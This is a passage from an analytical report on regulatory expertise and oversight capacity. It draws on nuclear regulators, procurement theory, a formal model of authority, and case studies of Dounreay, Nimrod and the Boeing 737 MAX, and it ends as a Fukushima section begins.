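Many countries give the regulator a technical support organisation, a standing body of specialists that supplies it with analysis and research. The IAEA's *Technical and Scientific Support Organizations Providing Support to Regulatory Functions* (2018) distinguishes two types. An internal one is a department of the regulator, as in the United States, Canada and Japan. An external one is a separate legal entity that works mainly for the regulator, as in Germany and Belgium, and in France until the end of 2024. Britain's regulator, ONR, also has in-house specialists but buys extra help under framework contracts. The IAEA's British example is a division of the engineering company Amec Foster Wheeler that worked for ONR and the defence nuclear regulator.

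The IAEA collected these figures for 2015:

| Organisation | Position | Permanent staff | Budget (million euros) | Share spent on research |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bel V, Belgium | Separate | 80 | 12 | 10% |
| GRS, Germany | Separate | 350 | 60 | 54% |
| IRSN, France | Separate | 1,624 | 280 | 41% |
| Technical Support Branch, Canada | Inside the regulator | 280 | 24 | 3–5% |
| Office of Nuclear Regulatory Research, United States | Inside the regulator | 205 | 90 | 55% |

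These numbers are old, and they do not measure the same thing in each country. The American figure covers only the research office of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, the US regulator, and omits specialists in its other offices. The French institute had duties well beyond reactor safety, such as advising the health and labour ministries on protecting workers and the public from radiation, and supporting the authority responsible for nuclear security. The figures therefore do not show that France had eight times as much reactor expertise as the United States.

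The American office had a budget of about €440,000 per member of staff, while the three European organisations had between €150,000 and €175,000, most likely because the American office paid outside laboratories for much of its research. The IAEA notes that internal support organisations commonly get additional help from laboratories and universities. Even a regulator with its own research department may therefore buy much of its research, and it needs staff who can specify and judge that work.

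A regulator can consult its internal specialists immediately, without running a tender or negotiating a contract, and they already know its procedures and the country's rules. But the IAEA warns that because they have no competitors, they need to take special care to keep their knowledge up to date.

An external organisation does not take part in the regulator's decisions, which makes it easier to tell the technical opinion from the decision. Many of these organisations also do a lot of research. This helps train new experts, and a large research staff can switch to safety assessments when the regulator is busy, but it makes the organisation more expensive. The regulator still needs its own specialists to decide what to ask the external organisation and whether to accept the answer. A small regulator may find it hard to disagree with a large and respected adviser.

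Staff from the Belgian, German, French and Korean support organisations helped write and review the IAEA's comparison, which unsurprisingly stresses how useful such bodies are. It does not try to show that one arrangement leads to safer plants. The case for either arrangement is based on reasoning about incentives and convenience, and both have worked for years in countries with large nuclear industries.

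### The French merger

Until the end of 2024, France's nuclear regulator, ASN, made the decisions, and a separate institute, IRSN, supplied most of the technical assessments behind them. The government tried to merge the two in 2023 but failed to get the change through parliament. It succeeded in 2024, and the two became a single authority, ASNR, on 1 January 2025.

The government wanted to build new reactors and keep existing ones running longer, which meant more work for both organisations. It argued that a single authority could pool scarce specialists and avoid the delays caused by passing files back and forth. The IAEA attributes much the same advantages to internal specialists.

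Opponents of the merger, including many IRSN staff, argued that separation from the regulator had protected the experts. An IRSN engineer could write that a licensee's evidence was inadequate without having to consider what the regulator wanted to do about it. IRSN also published many of its opinions, so outsiders could compare its advice with the regulator's decision. The opponents feared that a merged authority would settle disagreements between experts and decision-makers internally, and that specialists would leave during the reorganisation, just as the workload was growing.

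The American and Canadian examples suggest that a regulator can keep its experts in-house and still function well, so the objection about independence does not seem decisive. But a merged authority needs internal rules to protect the independence that the French system used to secure by employing the experts separately. Under GSG-12, regulators should record how they handled differing professional views, and in France it now matters a great deal whether the experts' dissent also reaches the public. The worry about departures is harder to dismiss. A reorganisation takes up managers' and specialists' time immediately, while simpler procedures save time only later, if at all.

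The merged authority is less than two years old. It is possible to tell by now whether staff are leaving, but too early to tell whether its technical judgements have become better or worse, because assessing a new reactor takes years and a mistake may stay hidden for much longer.

### Paying for the British regulator

Britain's ONR gets most of its money from charges on the companies it regulates. The IAEA accepts this method in GSG-12, with two restrictions. A regulator's budget should not depend on fines, because that would give the regulator a reason to find offences. The parts of government that promote nuclear power should not decide or approve the budget either. In Britain the energy department promotes nuclear power, so the Department for Work and Pensions sponsors ONR instead and answers to parliament for it.

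The invented pond unit shows roughly how cost recovery works. If all ten posts were filled and each person did 150 days of chargeable work a year, the unit could bill for 1,500 days. If salaries, offices, training and support cost £1.8 million a year, it would have to charge £1,200 a day to recover that. A licensee whose safety case took 25 days to assess would owe £30,000.

This method ties the regulator's income to its workload. If more companies apply to build reactors, they pay for more assessors, and the regulator does not have to compete with schools and hospitals for the money. The companies are legally required to pay, so they cannot punish an unwelcome decision by withholding money.

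A regulator funded by charges still has to hire before the work arrives, because a new assessor may need years of training. The income comes with the applications, so someone has to bear the cost until then. Licensees would also rather pay less, and a regulator can justify a busy assessor to them more easily than a specialist kept in reserve, even though GSG-12 expects it to be able to cope with departures and unexpected events.

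BEIS, then the energy department, reviewed ONR in *Office for Nuclear Regulation* (2022), as the law required. An independent reviewer led a team from BEIS and the Department for Work and Pensions that studied documents and interviewed more than 40 people outside ONR. They concluded that ONR was doing its job effectively and that people in Britain and abroad respected its technical ability. They also thought that its status as a public corporation, at arm's length from ministers, gave it enough financial and organisational freedom to build up its capacity. These findings are encouraging, but they are mostly evidence about ONR's reputation, because interviews can't show whether its specialists would have caught a particular error.

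When Britain left Euratom, the European nuclear treaty organisation, at the end of 2020, ONR became the national regulator for nuclear safeguards, the checks that nobody is diverting nuclear material to weapons. A European body had previously done much of this work, so ONR had to take on a larger role. The BEIS review records that ONR delivered all the required reports on time, and that the IAEA said ONR's first-year performance had exceeded expectations. A regulator can evidently build expertise in a new area when it has a clear task and a deadline.

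The reviewers did find weaknesses. ONR's departments sometimes worked in isolation, which made the organisation less efficient. ONR had combined the posts of chief executive and chief nuclear inspector in 2021, and some interviewees wondered whether one person could do both jobs in a major emergency. The reviewers asked ONR's board to examine how well the new structure, including certain individual roles, would cope with such events. ONR also needed a licence to share some technical information with organisations abroad. Licences usually took about six months, and five applications had already taken longer. These delays matter for expertise because the IAEA recommends foreign regulators as a source of advice, especially when they have already examined the same design.

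The reviewers' main concern about capacity was ONR's future work. Until then, ONR had mostly dealt with existing reactors, fuel plants, decommissioning and waste, together with a few large new reactors. It could now expect applications for small reactors, and for advanced designs that differ more from the ones its staff knew. The review concluded that these would put demands on both the number and the skills of ONR's specialists, but that nobody could yet tell how many applications would come or when. ONR therefore had to decide which specialists to recruit and train before it knew which reactors they would assess. The team also noted that the rules on ONR's fees might need updating.

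## How much expertise is enough to challenge a supplier

A regulator has to decide which specialists to hire and how good they must be. The best people in a subject usually work for the suppliers, and a regulator that tried to match them in every subject would become a second supplier. But if its staff can understand only the summary of a report, the regulator can make little use of its power to refuse.

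### Three levels of expertise

Doing a piece of work, finding faults in it, and choosing an expert and understanding their advice are three different skills. In the fuel pond example, the engineering firm's analyst did the work, and the licensee's engineer spotted the wrong heat load. A manager with no training in heat transfer could have done neither, but could still have found a consultant with no ties to the firm, asked for a second opinion and understood the answer.

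Challenging a supplier requires the ability to find faults, and it is not obvious that anyone can do this without having done the work. The sociologist Harry Collins spent so much time with physicists searching for gravitational waves that he could discuss the subject almost as an expert would. But he could not perform the experiments or work through the mathematics, according to a review in American Scientist of his book with Robert Evans. Collins and Evans call the ability to discuss a subject in this way interactional expertise, and the reviewer accepts that it is sometimes enough for practical purposes. However, someone who checks a supplier's work without being able to follow the mathematics will probably miss a mistake in it.

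Collins thinks that people seldom get even this far by talking alone. Cardiff University's *Three Dimensions of Expertise* summarises his later view that very few jobs let someone learn the language of a practice without contributing to it. An organisation that wants people who can find faults should therefore mostly hire people who have done the work, or something close to it. Someone who has modelled the cooling of chemical tanks, for instance, already knows most of the physics of a pond. *Expertise revisited II*, a later paper in the same line of research, calls such transferable knowledge "technical referred expertise" and distinguishes it from a transferable ability to judge claims.

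People who can only choose experts and read their reports can still check an expert's record and conflicts of interest, ask whether other experts agree, and notice when a report contradicts itself. But they usually can't tell whether the expert has answered a slightly easier question than the one that mattered.

Each duty needs roughly the following:

| Duty | Minimum ability | Example |
|---|---|---|
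| Producing an analysis | Doing the work | The contractor's analyst models the pond |
| Accepting or refusing a contractor's analysis | Finding faults | The licensee's engineer questions the heat load |
| Assessing a safety case | Finding faults | The regulator's assessor asks what happens if a valve leaks |
| Commissioning rare specialist work | Choosing and reading an expert, plus fault-finding in a neighbouring subject | A structural engineer hires a seismologist and reads the report |
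| Signing a permission | Choosing and reading an expert | A senior official relies on the assessor |
| Producing independent evidence | Doing the work | An AI institute designs and runs its own test |

### Why outside knowledge requires inside knowledge

Employing only people who can choose and read experts, and buying everything else, tends to fail, though it would be the cheapest arrangement. Cohen and Levinthal (1990) give the best-known explanation in *Absorptive Capacity*, which examines why some companies make better use of outside research than others. They define absorptive capacity as a firm's ability to recognise the value of new outside information, assimilate it and apply it, and argue that this ability depends largely on what the firm already knows about related subjects.

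Research on memory suggests that people learn by linking new ideas to ones they already have. In one experiment, students who already knew the programming language Pascal learned a second language, LISP, much more effectively than students who had never programmed. Companies that do their own research also seem to be better at using other people's, so research spending produces both new discoveries and the ability to understand outside ones. By the same reasoning, a regulator's research budget may be worth having even when it partly duplicates the industry's research.

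Cohen and Levinthal also think a firm can buy absorptive capacity only to a limited extent, whether by recruiting, hiring consultants or taking over another company, because much of the necessary knowledge is about the firm itself, such as its routines, its particular needs and who knows what. New technical staff take a long time to acquire it. One well-informed "gatekeeper" who passes on outside knowledge is not enough either, because colleagues need enough background to understand it. A consultant might report a small crack in the pond wall, for example, but somebody at the licensee has to know that the crack is next to the pipework the repair team is about to open.

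An organisation needs more in-house expertise when the subject is harder. A firm's own research adds more to its absorptive capacity (its ability to understand and use outside information) as that information gets harder to learn, and would add nothing if anyone could understand it. A ministry therefore needs a great deal of expertise to buy a safety analysis but hardly any to buy desks.

In a fast-moving field, a firm that stops investing in its absorptive capacity may never catch up, which Cohen and Levinthal call "lockout". The firm no longer understands the developments that would persuade it to invest again, and the cost of catching up grows. Cohen and Levinthal point out that a firm already needs some absorptive capacity to see what more would be worth. The same problem weakens a regulator's gap analysis, because a regulator needs some expertise to recognise what it lacks.

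The theory is about commercial innovation, whereas a regulator wants to find faults. The psychology behind it should still apply, because people also recognise a wrong claim by comparing it with something they know. The regulator's position may even be worse, since a company that falls behind eventually loses customers, while a regulator could fall behind for years without any comparable signal.

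### The smart buyer

Kettl (1994) reached a similar conclusion in *Sharing Power*, a study of US government contracting that covered programmes such as the clean-up of toxic waste sites and the production of nuclear weapons. He found that the government seldom bought in the truly competitive markets that supporters of contracting out had expected to keep suppliers efficient and honest, and that its problems grew as competition weakened. A buyer with many suppliers can learn a lot by comparing their offers, but a buyer with one or two has to rely much more on its own judgement. Kettl therefore argued that government must become a "smart buyer".

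Vann (2011), in *Institutional Dimensions of the Government's "Smart Buyer" Problem*, reduces Kettl's argument to three things a government must know: what to buy, whom to buy it from, and what it has bought. Kettl partly blamed bureaucratic barriers that stop information from moving within an agency. Vann found strong evidence in five cases that the offices responsible for the programme, the contract and the budget each had their own rules and outlook, which could conflict. An agency could therefore employ an engineer who spots a fault and still accept the work if the objection never reaches the person who approves it.

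Kettl (2016) later told Congress, in *Contracting Fairness*, that being a smart buyer "requires smart employees". The US Government Accountability Office keeps a list of the federal activities most prone to fraud, waste and mismanagement. By Kettl's analysis, poor contract management was a problem in half of the 32 areas then on the list, and better contract management had been essential in half of the 24 areas that had left it over 25 years. These counts rest on Kettl's own classification, and contract management involves much more than technical knowledge, so they support the general argument but do not show how many engineers an agency needs.

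Kelman, who led the reform of US federal procurement from 1993 to 1997, sets a lower technical standard in *Remaking Federal Procurement*. He writes that a government "need not know how to produce" what it buys, but has to be good at planning the purchase, selecting the supplier and administering the contract. He is right that the buyer need not be able to do the work itself, and his standard fits his examples of computers and job training fairly well, because the buyer can see whether the computers run and whether people find jobs. But an error in a safety analysis may have no visible effect for decades, so a buyer can't administer the contract properly unless it can find faults in the analysis.

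Kelman argued that agencies that spend most of their budgets on contracts should treat contract management as a core competence and a concern of their most senior people. At the time, the US Department of Energy spent 94% of its budget on contracts and NASA spent 78%.

### Who decides in practice

A regulator may have the legal right to decide and still not control the decision. In *Formal and Real Authority in Organizations*, Aghion and Tirole (1997) call the right to decide formal authority and effective control over decisions real authority. They use a simple economic model to explain how one party can hold formal authority while another holds real authority.

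A principal, such as a company's board, hires an agent, such as a manager, to find a project. They can carry out at most one. The principal's favourite project is worth B to the principal, and the agent's favourite is worth b to the agent. At first neither knows which project is which, and some would do serious harm. Both can investigate. The principal learns everything about the projects with probability E, at a cost of gₚ(E), and the agent does so with probability e, at a cost of gₐ(e).

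The principal's and the agent's interests overlap only partly. The principal expects to gain αB if the agent's favourite goes ahead, where α is between 0 and 1, and the agent expects to gain βb if the principal's favourite does.

Suppose the principal has formal authority. If it is informed, it picks its own favourite. If only the agent is informed, the agent proposes the project it likes best, and the principal approves it, because αB is better than nothing and a blind choice could be disastrous. If neither is informed, nothing happens. The expected payoffs are:

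Principal: EB + (1 − E)eαB − gₚ(E)

Agent: Eβb + (1 − E)eb − gₐ(e)

The agent has real authority whenever it is informed and the principal is not, which happens with probability (1 − E)e. Suppose, for illustration, that the agent is informed 90% of the time (e = 0.9) and the principal 20% (E = 0.2). The agent then decides in 72% of cases, although the principal has the final say in all of them. If the principal is informed 70% of the time, the agent's share falls to 27%.

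Aghion and Tirole show that overloaded or hurried principals lose real authority because they have less time to investigate. Late involvement has a similar effect. They remark that outside examiners who get involved only once a thesis is finished usually have to accept it. This supports the nuclear practice of agreeing on a method before the contractor runs its analysis.

More checking has a cost in this model. Each side investigates until a little more effort would cost as much as it brings in, which gives two conditions:

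Principal: (1 − αe)B = gₚ′(E)

Agent: (1 − E)b = gₐ′(e)

As E rises, the principal overrules the agent more often, so the agent gains less from being informed and makes less effort to find out. It may also withhold what it already knows. A subordinate agent benefits from a better-informed principal only if β is greater than e, so an expert agent whose interests differ from the principal's has reason to say little. In the model, an agent with the final say has no such reason. This suggests that developers might tell an AI institute without legal powers more than they would tell a regulator, though real companies also keep secrets from competitors and the public.

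Unlike this principal, a nuclear regulator does not have to approve a proposal that it cannot judge. In a footnote, Aghion and Tirole consider a case in which one plausible project would harm the principal. An uninformed principal can then withhold approval until the agent produces evidence that rules out the harmful project. A safety case works in much the same way.

But this solution requires what Aghion and Tirole call hard information, which the other side can verify instantly and without effort. A long fault analysis doesn't meet that standard. An expert can verify parts of it with some effort, but a reader who lacks the expertise to find its errors has to treat it as a suggestion. A regulator therefore needs expertise even when the law puts the whole burden of proof on the company.

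### A worked calculation

A simple formula gives a sense of how much the reviewer's ability matters. All the numbers here are illustrative. Let d be the probability that a supplier's claim is faulty, s the probability that a review catches the fault, and f the probability that it wrongly rejects a sound claim. The chance that an accepted claim is faulty is then:

d(1 − s) ÷ [d(1 − s) + (1 − d)(1 − f)]

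Suppose suppliers submit 1,000 claims, 200 of them are faulty (d = 0.2), and reviewers wrongly reject a tenth of the sound ones (f = 0.1). The reviewers then accept 720 sound claims. If they catch half of the faults, they also accept 100 faulty claims, and about 12% of the 820 accepted claims are faulty. If they catch 90%, they accept only 20 faulty claims, about 3% of the 740 accepted.

Now suppose the organisation has no such reviewer and hires an outside expert who catches 90% of faults. Its own staff still have to choose the right expert, ask the right question and understand the findings. Let q be the probability that they do all three. If they fail, the fault gets through, so the review catches a fault with probability 0.9q.

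| Who reviews the claim | Faults caught (s) | Faulty claims among those accepted | Share faulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moderate in-house reviewer | 0.50 | 100 of 820 | 12% |
| Strong in-house reviewer | 0.90 | 20 of 740 | 3% |
| Outside expert, weak staff (q = 0.4) | 0.36 | 128 of 848 | 15% |
| Outside expert, capable staff (q = 0.9) | 0.81 | 38 of 758 | 5% |

When staff are weak, the excellent outside expert helps less than a moderate in-house reviewer. The expert becomes the better choice only when q exceeds about 0.56. At q = 0.4, replacing the expert with a perfect one, who catches every fault, would reduce the share of faulty claims only from 15% to 14%. Keeping the original expert and raising q to 0.5 would reduce it to 13%.

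A value of 0.4 is not especially pessimistic. If staff have a 75% chance of choosing the right expert, the same chance of asking the right question and the same chance of understanding the answer, they will do all three only 42% of the time, assuming the chances are independent. To reach 0.9, they would have to succeed about 97% of the time at each step, which probably requires staff who could find at least some of the faults themselves.

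Being strict does not make up for a lack of expertise. A reviewer who rejects half of all claims at random catches half of the faulty ones but also rejects half of the sound ones, and the share of accepted claims that are faulty remains 20%. A reviewer's usefulness depends on the difference between the share of faulty claims rejected (s) and the share of sound claims rejected (f), which depends on the ability to tell good work from bad.

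### Shared blind spots and the supplier's own care

The formula treats all faults alike, although missing one that could cause an accident matters more than missing several trivial ones. It also leaves out where the reviewers were trained. Many regulators hire from the companies they oversee, and people who learned the subject at a supplier may share its analysts' assumptions. Cohen and Levinthal describe a related problem inside companies, where colleagues who share a specialised language work together easily but can become closed to outside ideas.

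Suppose that 30% of faults come from assumptions shared by everyone the supplier trained, and that former employees never notice those faults. A reviewer who used to work for the supplier and would otherwise catch 90% of faults now catches 63%, and the share of faulty claims among those accepted rises from about 3% to 9%. The real effect could be larger, because suppliers presumably correct most of the faults their own people can see before submission, so a higher proportion of the remaining faults are ones that similar people miss.

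A second reviewer helps only if they catch faults the first one misses. Two independent reviewers who each catch half of the faults will together catch 75%. This cuts the share of accepted claims that are faulty from 12% to 7%, though the two also reject more sound claims. A supplier's former employees are valuable reviewers because they know which shortcuts their old colleagues tend to take, but a regulator should not rely on them alone.

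Suppliers who expect competent review may also take more care, which would lower d. With d at 0.1 and a strong reviewer, only about 1% of accepted claims would be faulty. But a supplier might instead leave the checking to the reviewer, which would raise d. Aghion and Tirole note that closer checking reliably improves behaviour when both sides know in advance what would be wrong, as with tax evasion. In their own model, where the agent has to discover which project is good, closer checking reduces the agent's effort. Safety analysis has elements of both. An analyst knows that inventing data is wrong, but may have to work hard to discover that a standard method does not suit a particular pond.

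With a strong reviewer, suppliers' claims would have to be faulty about 56% of the time, rather than 20%, before as many accepted claims were faulty as with the moderate reviewer. So competent review is probably still worth having, even if it makes suppliers somewhat less careful.

### Could the state manage with less?

All of this assumes that the state has to judge technical claims itself. It could instead make companies pay for any harm they cause, require them to insure against it, or give them simple rules to follow. Each approach appeals partly because it seems to require fewer experts in government.

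Under strict liability, a company pays for damage whether or not it was careless. This gives it a reason to look for faults itself, and it already employs the people best able to find them. Strict liability works well for harms that are fairly common, easy to trace and small enough for the company to pay for, but badly for disasters. Suppose a company worth £10 billion runs a one-in-a-thousand risk each year of an accident that would cost £100 billion. The expected harm is £100 million a year, but the company can lose only what it has, so its expected loss is £10 million. It would have no financial reason to spend £50 million a year to remove the risk, although society would gain if it did.

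Compulsory insurance for the full £100 billion would correct this if an insurer could afford to provide it and price it properly. A new technology would have few past losses on which to base a price, so the insurer would need specialists who can challenge the company's claims. The expertise would still be necessary, but it would sit with the insurer instead of the government. Britain's nuclear licensees bear strict liability, yet the state still employs inspectors to assess their safety cases.

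Simple rules are a more serious alternative. Kelman, who led the reform that removed many of them, makes the case for them well. Rules preserve what an organisation has learned, so an aircraft mechanic doesn't have to work out afresh which parts to replace after a certain number of miles. They also save time, make favouritism harder and make decisions more predictable for companies. Following a rule that is occasionally wrong can even be sensible if people judging each case for themselves would make more mistakes. At the pond, an inspector with a stopwatch could check that operators can connect the spare pump within 12 hours.

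But somebody had to know enough about ponds to choose 12 hours, and somebody has to notice when hotter fuel makes that too long. Kelman recalls that Soviet technicians in Cuba in 1962 arranged their missiles in the pattern they used at home, which made them easy for American spy planes to find. Kelman also argues that organisations find it hard to change rules they have adopted, and that the wider benefits of having rules rarely justify one that usually leads to bad decisions. Rules can therefore reduce the number of experts a regulator needs for routine inspections, especially of a stable technology, but they help much less when the technology changes faster than the regulator can rewrite them.

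Some evidence suggests that discretion works better than rules when officials are competent. Brunjes (2016) found that US federal contracts were less likely to end early if agencies used simplified procedures, which give public managers wide discretion over a contract's design. Brunjes takes this as a sign that managers use their expertise to design better contracts. The evidence is only suggestive, because agencies mostly use these procedures for smaller purchases, and because a buyer who cannot recognise bad work would also end few contracts early.

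## What past failures and successes show about competence

After a disaster it is easy to conclude that the overseer lacked expertise. But an expert who never receives the relevant document will miss the fault too, and one who finds it may be unable to stop the work. Three questions help to tell these problems apart:

1. Did anyone in the overseeing body know enough to see the fault?
2. Did that person see the material that would have revealed it?
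3. Could the body act on the finding?

An overseer can stop a fault only if it employs someone who knows enough, that person sees the right material, and the overseer can act. Suppose, for illustration, that the chances of meeting these conditions are 90%, 50% and 90%, and that they are independent. The overseer would then stop about 41% of faults. Better experts could raise this to 45% at most, while a 90% chance of seeing the right material would raise it to 73%. In practice the chances are linked, because an expert knows which documents to ask for.

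For five well-known cases the answers are roughly these:

| Case | Overseer | Knew enough? | Saw the material? | Could act? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dounreay, 1998 | The licensee | Too little | Yes | Yes |
| Nimrod aircraft, 2005 | Ministry of Defence project team | Unclear | Had it, but did not read it carefully | Yes |
| Boeing 737 MAX, 2012–2017 | US Federal Aviation Administration | In part | Mostly not | Yes, but it delegated many decisions |
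| Fukushima, before 2011 | Japan's nuclear regulator | In part | Apparently | On paper, but it was too close to the industry |
| EPR reactor, 2009 | British, French and Finnish regulators | Yes | Yes | Yes |

### Dounreay: a licensee that had lost its own experts

Dounreay was once Britain's centre for developing fast-breeder reactors. Its licensee, the UK Atomic Energy Authority, had spent about four years reorganising itself and relied increasingly on contractors. In May 1998 a digger cut through a power cable, and the part of the site that handled nuclear fuel lost electricity for 16 hours. On 1 June a team of ten, nearly all from the Health and Safety Executive, began a safety audit. The audit's terms of reference, which a minister gave to Parliament (Hansard, 1998), listed "the effects of contractorisation" first.

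The team published its findings and 143 recommendations in September. The Independent's *Chronic safety faults at Dounreay* quotes its conclusion that reorganisation had "so weakened the management and technical base" that UKAEA was not in a good position to decommission the site, which was its main task there. UKAEA depended too heavily on contractors for key functions. About 1,000 fuel elements, some of them jammed, remained in a reactor that had shut down in 1977, and UKAEA had not yet developed a way to remove them. The inspectors also suspected that UKAEA had been running plants "without clear knowledge of some of the risks", according to The Irish Times' *`Chronic problems' at nuclear plant*.

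UKAEA didn't have enough people who understood the plant, even though it ran the site, could inspect anything on it, and could have refused a contractor's work at any time. The inspectors added that managers tended to be "self-referencing" and had accepted standards that the rest of the nuclear industry would have rejected. An organisation that compares itself only with its own past is unlikely to notice that it is losing expertise.

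HSE's inspectors had the knowledge, and they had been worried for some time. HSE served two improvement notices on Dounreay in 1995 and two more in October 1996, a minister told Parliament (Hansard, 1996). The same minister described staff numbers and the work of contractors as operational matters for UKAEA. HSE had also written a memorandum that criticised the site's waste management and complained that the danger of an accidental chain reaction was "not being afforded the respect it deserves". Nuclear Engineering International reported that HSE did not publish the memorandum at first because UKAEA regarded some of the matters as commercially confidential. HSE had planned to carry out the audit in mid-1997 but postponed it to take account of UKAEA's own review, according to The Herald's *Inspectors begin Dounreay safety audit*. HSE therefore let about a year pass before it examined the whole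 organisation, although it knew about the problems and had legal powers.

UKAEA accepted the need for a "culture change" but, according to Nuclear Engineering International, stressed the audit's conclusion that the site was under proper control and safe at the time. The chief inspector, Laurence Williams, agreed that there were no acute safety problems. Dounreay is therefore evidence that a licensee can lose the expertise it needs, but not that the loss caused an accident.

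Dounreay also shows how slowly such problems can be fixed. The Independent reported that, around the time the audit began, UKAEA had already decided it wanted a stronger management team of its own, but it planned to take senior posts back in-house only after its contract with the consultants WS Atkins ended in 2001. By 2001 HSE had closed 89 of the 143 recommendations. Half of the remaining 54 needed several more years, and the other half were strategic, some with timescales of decades. HSE's *Outcome of 1998 Safety Audit of Dounreay Nuclear Licensed Site* records that the last ones were closed by April 2008, almost ten years after the audit. In June 2026 inspectors rated the site's organisational capability green, according to ONR's *Dounreay* (2026).

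### Nimrod: a safety case that the customer did not read carefully

On 2 September 2006, Royal Air Force Nimrod XV230, a surveillance aircraft, caught fire over Afghanistan, and all 14 people on board died. The defence company BAE Systems had already drawn up a safety case for the Nimrod with a Ministry of Defence project team, and QinetiQ, another defence company, had acted as independent adviser.

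The government asked Charles Haddon-Cave, a barrister, to investigate the accident, and he published his review in October 2009. He called the safety case "a lamentable job from start to finish" (quoted in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre, *The Nimrod Review*). The safety case contained many errors and missed the most important dangers. He considered it the best opportunity to prevent the accident.

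In *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, Haddon-Cave blamed BAE Systems, and three of its managers in particular, but he held that the ministry's project team also bore substantial responsibility. The team had left the project to a relatively junior person without adequate supervision, and it had not made sure that the people who operated the aircraft took part in BAE's work. He also found that the team had failed to act as an "intelligent customer" at any stage and had not read BAE's reports carefully.

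This case differs from Dounreay because the ministry had the reports but failed to read them. As the customer, it could have sent them back. It is less clear whether its staff knew enough to find the errors, because nobody with the right knowledge seems to have tried. The armed forces employed people who flew and maintained Nimrods every day, and some of them might well have noticed a missing hazard if the team had shown them the analysis. So a ministry can employ the right experts and still fail as a customer if it treats reviewing a safety case as an administrative task and gives it to whoever is available.

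The ministry had paid QinetiQ, an outside adviser, to review the safety case, but this second review did not fix the process. Human Factors 101's *A failure of leadership, culture and priorities* quotes Haddon-Cave's regret that the ministry and QinetiQ "did not ask some intelligent questions", and adds that the ministry had "outsourced its thinking" along with the safety case. The safety case had formally passed through three organisations, but each could assume that another had done the hard checking.

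At least one web page, *The validity of the Nimrod Review (2009)*, publicly criticises the review. The ministry accepted 80 of its 84 recommendations, which Haddon-Cave (2009) welcomed in *Nimrod Review*. The recommendations included a new independent authority for military airworthiness and a new approach to safety cases. Accepting a recommendation does not necessarily mean accepting the finding behind it, but the ministry had more reason than anyone to dispute what he wrote about its own team.

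### The 737 MAX: an agency that did not see the change

When the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) reviewed the Boeing 737 MAX, its staff had all the legal power and some of the knowledge they needed, but they saw little of the part that mattered. Boeing applied for approval in June 2012, presenting the aircraft as a modified version of an older 737, and the FAA approved it in March 2017. One crashed in Indonesia on 29 October 2018 and another in Ethiopia on 10 March 2019, killing a total of 346 people.

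Both crashes involved the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS), flight-control software that pushed the aircraft's nose down by moving the horizontal stabiliser on its tail. The software relied on a sensor that measures the angle between the wing and the oncoming air. If the sensor gave a false reading, MCAS could push the nose down when nothing was wrong.

The FAA asked the Joint Authorities Technical Review (JATR), a team of 28 specialists and an independent chairman, to review how it had approved the 737 MAX's flight controls. The specialists came from the FAA, NASA and nine other aviation authorities. JATR's *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019) describes in unusual detail who knew what.

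US law lets the FAA delegate parts of its work to qualified people in the companies it regulates. About 1,500 people at Boeing worked in the unit that held this delegated authority. The FAA office that supervised them had 45 staff, including 24 engineers, six of them senior. The office covered five families of Boeing aircraft and assigned two technical staff to each. Some of these staff were new engineers with limited airworthiness experience.

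A ratio alone proves little, even one that looks alarming. JATR noted that most aviation authorities delegate, and its members thought that extensive delegation need not reduce safety if the FAA stays involved. They complained that the FAA had not stayed involved. It had at first kept the approval of system safety documents about MCAS for itself, then handed it to Boeing's unit.

Meanwhile, Boeing extended MCAS, which it had designed for certain high-speed turns, to low speeds to improve how the aircraft behaved close to a stall. This made a fairly mild function much more aggressive. But Boeing did not update some of the documents it had given the FAA, and the description of MCAS was scattered across several of them. The FAA received only a summary of Boeing's hazard assessment, too late to influence the design, while the details and some important assumptions stayed in Boeing's internal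 papers. JATR concluded that FAA engineers could not have learned from the documents they were given how MCAS was built, which signals it used or how far it could move the stabiliser.

The FAA group that decided what training pilots needed also did not fully know about the MCAS software. Information about it was removed from the draft manual for flight crews during certification, so the group could not judge whether pilots needed training on it.

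JATR's members believed that if the FAA had been involved in certifying MCAS, the design would probably have become safer. Based on their findings, a well-informed engineer might have questioned a test of whether pilots could control the aircraft after the stabiliser had moved by mistake for three seconds. The test assumed a speed of 0.2 degrees a second, or 0.6 degrees in all, but MCAS could move the stabiliser at 0.27 degrees a second, or 0.81 degrees in three seconds. If a surprised pilot needed eight seconds to react, the stabiliser would have moved almost 2.2 degrees, more than three times as far as in the test.

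An engineer could also have questioned a probability in Boeing's safety analysis. A wrong activation of MCAS was classed as hazardous, so its probability had to be no more than one in 10 million. Boeing reached this figure by multiplying the chance that the system would fail by a one-in-a-thousand chance that the aircraft would be in a certain part of its flight envelope. The system itself could therefore fail a thousand times as often and still meet the limit. JATR observed that this was not the standard method, and that the one-in-a-thousand figure came from guidance meant for choosing test flights.

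These questions need expertise, and the FAA's certification staff included very few specialists in at least one important subject, human factors. Nobody designed a test of how pilots would cope with MCAS. The three-second assumption dated back decades, to a time when crews watched the autopilot constantly, and JATR could not work out what evidence supported it. Yet research elsewhere in the FAA had shown that private pilots may need many seconds, and sometimes minutes, to recognise a malfunction and respond. NASA had found that airline pilots also took longer than the guidance assumed.

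The FAA's shortage of expertise and its lack of access made each other worse, because an office with few experienced engineers has reason to delegate more, and the more it delegates, the less its engineers learn about the aircraft. JATR recommended that the FAA have enough experienced engineers that staffing would no longer limit which work it kept for itself. It also found signs that Boeing employees doing the FAA's work were under undue pressure, and that company procedures discouraged them from taking a problem straight to the FAA.

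JATR met for only four weeks in total, and export controls and accident-investigation rules kept some information from it. Its recommendations did not need unanimous support. It could not establish how experienced the 18 less senior engineers were, so it repeatedly used "may" in its findings on staffing. It also knew from the start which system to examine, whereas the FAA's engineers would have had to pick out MCAS from a very large set of documents about the whole aircraft.

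JATR also found that the FAA and Boeing had followed the rules for deciding whether the MAX needed a new certificate or only an amended one. Those rules focused on what was new and what the new parts affected. The sensor was not new, so the process did not lead anyone to examine how it would work with MCAS. An agency can check everything its rules require and still miss a dangerous combination, unless someone is able and willing to look beyond the rules.

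### Japan's regulator before Fukushima

On 11 March 2011 an earthquake and tsunami knocked out power at Fukushima Daiichi, a nuclear station owned by the Tokyo Electric Power Company (TEPCO), and three of the station's reactors melted down. The regulator at the time, the Nuclear and Industrial Safety Agency (NISA), was part of the ministry that also promoted nuclear power.

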